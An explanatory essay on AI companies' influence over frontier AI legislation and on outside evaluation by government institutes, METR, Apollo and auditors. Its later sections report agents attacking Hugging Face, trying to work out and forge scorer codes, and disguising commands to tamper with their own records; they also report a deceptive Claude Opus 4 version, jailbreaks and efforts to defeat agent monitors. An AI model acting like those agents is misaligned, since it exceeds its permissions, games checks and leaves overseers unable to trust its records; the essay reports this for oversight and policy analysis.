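Few legislators or their staff have trained or tested a frontier model, so when they write a law on AI, they have to ask people who have. Most of those people work for an AI company or used to.

### From the laboratory to the legislature

Companies' findings can make politicians more willing to act. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the state's first frontier AI safety bill, and asked a group of academics what the state should do instead. Their final report, published in June 2025, cited recent disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI that their models were getting closer to being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The group recommended transparency rules, and a few months later Newsom signed SB 53, which contained many of them.

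Companies also supply documents that legislators can copy. In October 2025 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, proposed a federal law in *Be It Enacted*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. The law would require developers of widely used models to publish a "Model Specification", which sets out how a model should behave. OpenAI had been publishing such a document, under almost the same name, since 2024. Companies can follow a rule copied from existing practice, but it leaves out whatever they chose not to do.

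People also move between companies and governments. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist of its British counterpart. A government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would have had few candidates with their experience. But officials who may want to return to the industry have a reason to stay on good terms with its companies.

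Companies and their executives also spend money on politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that set out to defeat Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) makes a good case for building law on company practice. He compares safety frameworks to the first version of a product. They are vague and thinly justified, but companies can try them out and improve them. Research on AI risks could take decades to mature, and detailed rules written before then could be badly wrong. So he wants policymakers to encourage companies to develop their practices quickly and keep revising them. He asks critics to worry less about rigour and more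 about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions they list.

Customers complain when a product doesn't work, but a company's own staff may be the only people who see its safety framework fail, so Karnofsky's approach depends on companies reporting their failures. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company soon after he wrote the article.

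### Research as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge are the strongest critics of this influence. They call safety techniques "mechanisms of change" when companies use them to secure lighter future rules. They cite Amodei's remark about the "nascency" of evaluations, as well as OpenAI, which in 2023 called the testing of AI risks "nascent" and told the US government to focus on helping it mature.

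The clearest example of companies' success in shaping the law concerns open-source software. Google told European legislators that the AI Act should exempt open-source software because such software was critical to innovation, and the final Act exempted much of it. In California, the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for similar exemptions throughout SB 1047. Where open-source software is exempt, companies gain from a loose definition of "open source", and Meta has applied the term to models that many experts don't consider open.

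Yew and Judge compare company safety measures to backburning, in which firefighters start a controlled fire to stop a larger one. A company that already has a framework, a set of tests and an outside evaluator can present regulation as support for what it already does. Government institutes that work with the companies make those tests look more authoritative. This is a reason to ask what else a company gains from a test it invented, but not to ignore a good test, since Yew and Judge accept that the techniques may still protect people.

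Their evidence shows what companies asked for and that they sometimes got it, but not that legislators would have decided differently without the technical arguments. The European exemption for open-source models, for instance, also had support from researchers and small companies, and the Act's safety duties still apply to the most powerful models.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticises the broader argument that governments should wait for more evidence before they regulate. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California told Newsom there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Newsom wrote in his veto message that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Casper and colleagues set a passage from the Lofgren letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about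 tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. They call the shared strategy "deny and delay".

The resemblance doesn't prove Newsom was wrong. Tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence that people were dying, whereas in 2024 nobody had evidence of an AI model causing mass casualties. Casper and colleagues have a better argument, about where evidence comes from. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers couldn't learn from it.

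Casper and colleagues separate rules about what AI companies may build from rules that make them document and disclose what they do. They list 15 goals for disclosure and research rules, and argue that governments should not postpone such rules for lack of evidence, because the rules would produce that evidence. Suppose models cause ten serious incidents a year, companies disclose two, and legislators won't act until they see five in one year. The legislators would never act, but a law that only required companies to report incidents would show them all ten.

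Casper and colleagues also point out that a 2024 article in favour of evidence-based AI policy did not list the company ties of five of its 17 authors. Its publishers later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, then helped lead the group that advised Newsom. The group recommended mandatory transparency, much as Casper and colleagues would have wanted, rather than the further delay one would expect if industry ties had decided the result.

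### What experts and public records show about capture

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. The experts mainly worried about weak rules, no rules, or rules that pursue some goals at the expense of others.

| Channel of influence | Experts who mentioned it |
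|---|---|
| Steering which problems officials pay attention to | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of the information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to people with high status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The most commonly mentioned channel, influencing which issues officials work on, usually leaves no record, unlike lobbying. A company that persuades officials to spend a year on biological weapons instead of chatbots' effects on children may never have to oppose a bill about chatbots and children. The figures count opinions, so they can't show how often each channel works.

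Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for regulatory capture in the written comments that US agencies invite before they make rules or guidance. Legal scholars have warned that companies can overwhelm regulators with technical material, which favors whoever has the most experts. Tran and colleagues collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After removing very short comments and mass campaigns, they used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

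In a comment of average length, a business cited about four sources, fewer than most other organisations. Civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry is capturing regulators with information.

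These numbers probably understate what AI companies contribute. Companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites, and the study generally counts those pages as websites rather than research. It also leaves out papers and reports attached to a comment, so a long risk report that a company attached would not be counted. Most of the businesses were not frontier developers. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

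Tran and colleagues don't know whether the comments changed any rules. An earlier study they cite found that when agencies cited a comment, the binding text did not change about two-thirds of the time. Companies can also influence officials in private meetings, through the press or in testimony to Congress, and the most important American laws on frontier AI so far have come from state legislatures. So Tran and colleagues' study is good evidence that companies aren't flooding the public comment process, but it provides little evidence about the channels that worried the experts most.

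### How safety frameworks became law

SB 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Anthropic objected in July 2024. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for disasters but not to punish poor safety practices before any harm occurred, and it opposed creating a new agency. Legislators made several of the changes it asked for. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

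OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle frontier safety and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta warned that it would discourage developers from releasing open models. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. The companies were divided, and although Anthropic got many of its changes into the bill, some of its competitors then helped to defeat it.

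SB 53 is milder, requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish but not specifying which tests they must run. Before the final vote, legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025. OpenAI did not, and asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law partly accommodates this request by letting the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Trade associations whose members include Google and Meta opposed the bill, but Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it.

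New York's RAISE Act changed more after legislators passed it in June 2025. The version they passed banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The AI Alliance called the bill unworkable. Anthropic took no formal position, but its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the bill was too broad and could hurt small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and asked Congress for a national law.

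The European Union's AI Act set general duties for developers of the most powerful models, and the Commission then appointed independent experts to write a code of practice explaining how companies could meet them. About a thousand people and organisations took part in the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that AI developers had better access to the drafters than civil society did. The code came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act.

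In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed that a developer should set thresholds for severe risks and say what it will do when a model reaches them. All of these rules use that idea.

| Text | Who sets the thresholds | If the risk is too high | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | The company | The company promises not to develop or release the model | None |
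| EU code of practice | The company, which must explain them to the AI Office | The company commits not to go ahead until the risk is acceptable | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The company must follow its own framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The company | The company must follow its own framework | 72 hours |

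The American laws leave out the most demanding part of the Seoul promise. Under them, a company that can't make a model safe enough has to stop only if its own framework requires it. The laws add incident reporting and fines, neither of which was in the Seoul promise. California also protects whistleblowers, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. That last duty covers models that never reach the public and may never have a system card.

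### Whether the law only writes down existing practice

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. That is largely true for a company that already has a framework and publishes system cards. But the law also applies to companies that did less, and ten of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul promise had not fully kept it by the deadline. Anthropic argued that, without a law, competition would give companies a growing reason to cut back on safety and disclosure.

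The law is better at requiring disclosure than at stopping developers from weakening their frameworks. A developer in California can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Fines may not deter a large company, since one with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Such a company has more to fear from the publicity than from the fine.

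In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require for a model so capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. When a law is ambiguous, a court can ask what the legislators meant, but here the accused company had written the rule. Because companies write these frameworks themselves, they have a reason to keep them vague.

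Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Mowshowitz sees this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". He worries that any company could treat a mandatory risk report the same way, meeting the written requirements while ignoring their purpose.

Anthropic has a reasonable explanation. It wants its voluntary policy to go further than the law and to change as the technology does, and it might promise less if the Attorney General could fine it for missing an experimental goal. Most employers would also rather not make every internal goal legally binding. The serious drawback for the public is that Anthropic can drop a promise without violating its legal framework if the promise appears only in the voluntary policy, and readers of that policy may think the law protects them when it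 doesn't. California's ban on misleading statements limits what the company can say about managing catastrophic risks in either document, but it doesn't force Anthropic to keep a promise it has openly withdrawn.

Laws that follow company practice also tend to fall behind it. In September 2026 Altman wrote that frameworks such as OpenAI's own had served their purpose but focused on the release of finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now also writes a "safety case", an argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, before a large round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. New York will start enforcing a duty to publish frameworks less than four months after Altman called for new tools. Altman is probably right that safety rules should cover development, because the Hugging Face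 attack happened during testing before release.

### The companies ask for binding rules

The companies became much more willing to ask for binding law in the autumn of 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes how several of them published proposals or endorsements within hours of each other on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, who founded and chairs Google DeepMind, backed a call from the British prime minister for a global pact to keep AI under human control. That week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

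Amodei made the most detailed proposal. He thinks an AI safety law should have at least five elements, which Common Dreams summarises:

- Risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. Existing state laws concentrate more on models that companies release.
- Independent testing and auditing, with government power to block a model it considers unsafe.
- Embedded evaluators in AI companies.
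- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, possibly through the wait of 60 to 90 days.
- Safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance the frontier further.

These go far beyond SB 53, which leaves the decision to release a model with its developer. They also answer part of Yew and Judge's criticism, because the government would make the final decision. But much depends on who writes the standards. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. He notes that the leading companies already pay for outside tests, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences.

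In a shorter memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. They also want companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. They say shared standards would keep more cautious companies from losing ground to competitors. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

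Their most unusual proposal is to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If it always gave the right word a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity would be 8. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and promises to publish its own progress.

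Regulators would like a number they can check. Most current laws use the computing power used in training, which is easy to define but a poor guide to ability, since better methods can produce a stronger model with the same amount. Perplexity is closer to ability, but it depends on the test text and on how the model divides words into pieces, so different companies' figures may not be comparable. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests, which helps. But if legislators adopted it, a measurement that one company chose would help decide when every company had to stop.

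OpenAI also proposes that the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so the company's own models might have trouble meeting this standard. The proposal therefore doesn't seem self-serving, unless OpenAI also gets to decide what counts as adequate monitoring.

The two companies have taken different positions on federal preemption. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and in 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to block state laws without replacing them with a federal one. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, argued that AI at roughly today's level should face few new burdens and should not be subject to a "50-state patchwork". OpenAI was distinguishing ordinary AI from superintelligence,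 so it can consistently want strict limits on the latter. But models have become much more capable since then, and a law that preempted state rules for "today's" AI could cover systems that OpenAI now thinks need limits.

Under Ball's proposal, developers would disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks, and in return states could not pass certain kinds of AI laws for three years. Existing courts would still handle lawsuits over actual harm. Three years is a long time in this field. A state that had accepted such a bargain in October 2025 could not have passed those kinds of laws in response to the Hugging Face attack until late 2028.

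Some critics, including the Times Leader in its editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*, suspect that companies want regulation because it would protect them from lawsuits. That suspicion doesn't fit Amodei's proposal, which would leave existing liability in place.

### The charge of capture

David Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture, a charge he had made before. He argues that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but companies that adapt many small models cannot. Vice President JD Vance had already said companies begging for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", as TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports.

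Sacks is right that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1% of it, and a company with revenue of $50 million spends 40%. But legislators can avoid most of the problem by exempting small companies. California's framework requirement applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The objection is much stronger against a law that has no such threshold, or whose threshold still covers companies that only adapt someone else's model. VandeHei and Allen add that an exemption has a drawback, since small models that anyone can download and modify can be dangerous too.

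Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many people at the companies sincerely believe what they say about safety. But he adds that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals while they raise money from investors. He fears that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel" that decides which risks are acceptable and who may compete. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, also thinks the safety concerns are partly genuine. But she finds the timing of the companies' calls for a slower pace suspicious, because Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) are undercutting American companies on price.

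The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes could hurt Anthropic commercially. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. The wait would use up roughly half to three-quarters of that lead if it delayed the American companies' progress by the full amount and their foreign rivals didn't have to wait. But Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese companies down. Anyone worried about regulatory capture should consider these policies together, since one could protect a company even if another hurts it.

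A company's motives are a poor test of the law it proposes, because it may ask for a good rule to hurt a rival or sincerely propose a bad one. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, offer more useful criteria in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their response to the AI employees' letter. They want rules that apply only to development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage, and that don't concentrate power in a few firms. They also want the government to improve its own ability to understand AI research, which would make it less dependent on the companies whichever rules it adopted.

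Other critics, including Casar and Sanders, whose bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, think Amodei's proposed limits are far too weak. If companies propose strict-sounding rules early, legislators may treat those rules as the most that anyone could reasonably ask for. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described this kind of agenda-setting, which could happen even if every rule Amodei proposed improved on current law.

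### What Congress has done

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. VandeHei and Allen wrote on 2 December that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will have a new chance to set limits when they take control of Congress in January, possibly with help from sceptical Republicans. But legislation moves slowly, and Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

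In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks they could probably get the four Republican senators they would need to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks that would be very hard, or would mean weakening a bill until it was of little use.

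He sees better prospects for narrower measures. Large majorities might support making companies protect their model weights from theft and tightening controls on chip exports to China. There are also signs of support for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress, and requiring a way to shut models down. California has already enacted versions of whistleblower protection and incident reporting. None of the measures on Wiblin's list is among Amodei's five.

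## Research and testing outside the companies

Amodei's proposals and the new audit rules in Illinois both depend on someone other than the developer being able to test a model and judge the results. Outside organisations called third-party evaluators already do some of this work by testing developers' models or checking their safety claims. They all have less access and less computing power than a company's own researchers, and some are not very independent.

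| Who does the work | Access to models | Money and computing power | Independence from developers | Power to act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Early access, by agreement with each company | Public budgets | High, though politicians set their priorities | Can warn the rest of government but can't stop a release |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Whatever each company grants | Donations, plus free use of companies' models | They need companies to invite them back | Can publish, often after the company has removed confidential details |
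| Commercial auditors | By contract, or by law where audits are compulsory | Fees | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Can refuse approval, which matters if a law attaches consequences |
| Universities | Mostly what any customer gets, plus open-weight models | Grants, with little computing power | High, except where companies fund the work | Can publish |
| Industry bodies | Potentially very good | Members' fees | Low without a regulator behind them | Can discipline members who need to belong |

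### Government institutes

UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Taxpayers fund both. Britain started its institute with £100 million in 2023, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American one in 2024.

In 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of request, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testing programme had confirmed this. But UK AISI couldn't properly test the final version, and OpenAI had no obligation to delay the release until it had done so.

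CAISI's warnings had more effect in 2025, when it found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A company has a strong incentive to quickly fix a flaw that exposes its customers to criminals.

The institutes don't need permission to test open-weight models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI has a stake in such comparisons, because the Trump administration has told it to guard against foreign rules that burden American companies. But anyone can download the DeepSeek model and repeat the test.

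Neither institute can keep a model off the market, as the European Commission can.

### Nonprofit evaluators

OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But outside evaluators often got very little access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* said in 2024 that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023, before their release, but seemed to have had no special access since.

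METR's access has improved a great deal. For an October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The 2026 entries in METR's *Updates* include pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It relies on donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is large for a nonprofit, but only about 0.05% of what Anthropic has raised from investors.

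METR has publicly disagreed with a company that gave it access. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development. The models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the survey. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, one in six employees overall could still disagree. But METR published its review in May, three months after the report, and Anthropic did not have to change anything.

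METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of individual models. It examined whether AI agents inside the participating companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, which would help cover powerful models that a company never releases.

Apollo Research had a more immediate effect on a release in 2025. It tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found a strong tendency to deceive, and advised Anthropic not to release that version. The warning worked because Anthropic was willing to listen to it. Anthropic trained the model further and published Apollo's advice in the system card.

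### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After the attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They published their findings ten days later in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that its agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for any further data. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis. A year-long investigation at that rate would use about $24 million worth of access, a third of what METR had just raised.

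At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and provided a second, overlapping set of nearly 1,200. METR then chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Without the later visits, METR would have published a much less reliable report.

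The investigation found that the agents were probably not trying to steal the answers, the most obvious explanation of the attack. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove they had completed their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained dishonestly. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

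METR also found that agents had researched how to tamper with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, they disguised at least one command as another. The experiments were small, but they matter to anyone who relies on such transcripts to catch misbehaviour. Hiding the test answers more carefully would not solve that problem.

METR and OpenAI had agreed in advance on seven questions, which excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether its planned remedies would work and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He has yet to prove that, but a court can order a company to produce records, which METR could not do.

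The investigators also couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to the model too. So METR could study what the agents had done but not test what they would do in other circumstances.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. Sol missed a large amount of data when making one early chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read. METR found no specific case of Sol lying, but was not confident it would have noticed.

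OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It let METR quote agents' raw reasoning only thirty times, although the private version had more than 100 such passages. METR says the published report leaves out nothing important to its conclusions, apart from removals it explicitly notes.

METR also admits it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any evaluator that needs an invitation from companies faces the same pressure.

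A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. The board, which investigates American plane crashes, can compel companies to provide evidence and decides what to publish. It can't impose fines or order changes, but the aviation regulator has to respond to its recommendations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of an AI incident, which could take weeks or months, should trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check the developer's remedies.

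### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators would already know how a company works when an incident happens, while investigators who arrive afterward have to learn this before they can find out what went wrong. In his September essay, Amodei said embedded evaluators should report incidents, examine how a company trains its models and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

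There is some evidence that this kind of access helps. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each placed one researcher at OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

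Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

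Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, meets that standard much better. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data. METR can describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Outsiders in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

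In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. Another weakness in the comparison with banks is that a bank examiner has legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it.

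OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo's agreement is the most detailed, and its terms are much tighter than those of METR's arrangement with Anthropic. These details come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

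| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models might secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Only authorised employees whom OpenAI selects |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and legally privileged material | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because it is unfavourable |
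| What the evaluator can say about removals | What kind of material it was, and whether removal was justified | How it affects the conclusions |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. If an employee tells them something important, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers at least know that the question remains open.

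The other agreements are also limited. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment but will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce has six weeks to assess some of OpenAI's tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz is glad OpenAI is doing this but says it falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised.

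OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), he and one of the others believe they were fired over how they communicated with third-party evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. If he is right, evaluators may learn less from OpenAI's staff than would be expected from their formal access.

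The companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. They worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and evaluators can be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. These risks are a good reason to make evaluators use company laptops and to leave some details unpublished, but a much weaker reason to prevent evaluators from checking whether a company keeps its promises.

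### Audit laws and lenient auditors

An auditor checks a company against a standard and gives a verdict others can rely on. AI auditing has nothing comparable to accounting's long-established standards and licences, and Illinois's SB 315 is not yet in force.

Two California bills took different approaches to building an AI auditing profession. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also receive complaints about their conduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm from their models.

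Ball, the former White House adviser, explains the reasoning behind such schemes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write standards and certify developers. Developers who chose to join would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. Ball argues that private bodies can pay staff more than a government agency can and change their standards faster. If several compete, he adds, one may find a better way to measure risk.

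But certifiers may also compete by being lenient. A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and a certifier that fails too many developers will lose business. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found strong evidence of this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%.

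The researchers then changed the system for a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

A legislature could copy much of this for AI by having developers pay into a common fund and letting a public agency choose the auditor. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can audit a frontier developer and some have other business with it. Repeating the measurements would require a second team with the same access. It would also be harder to tell whether an audit was accurate, because measuring the risk from a model is much less precise than measuring smoke from a chimney.

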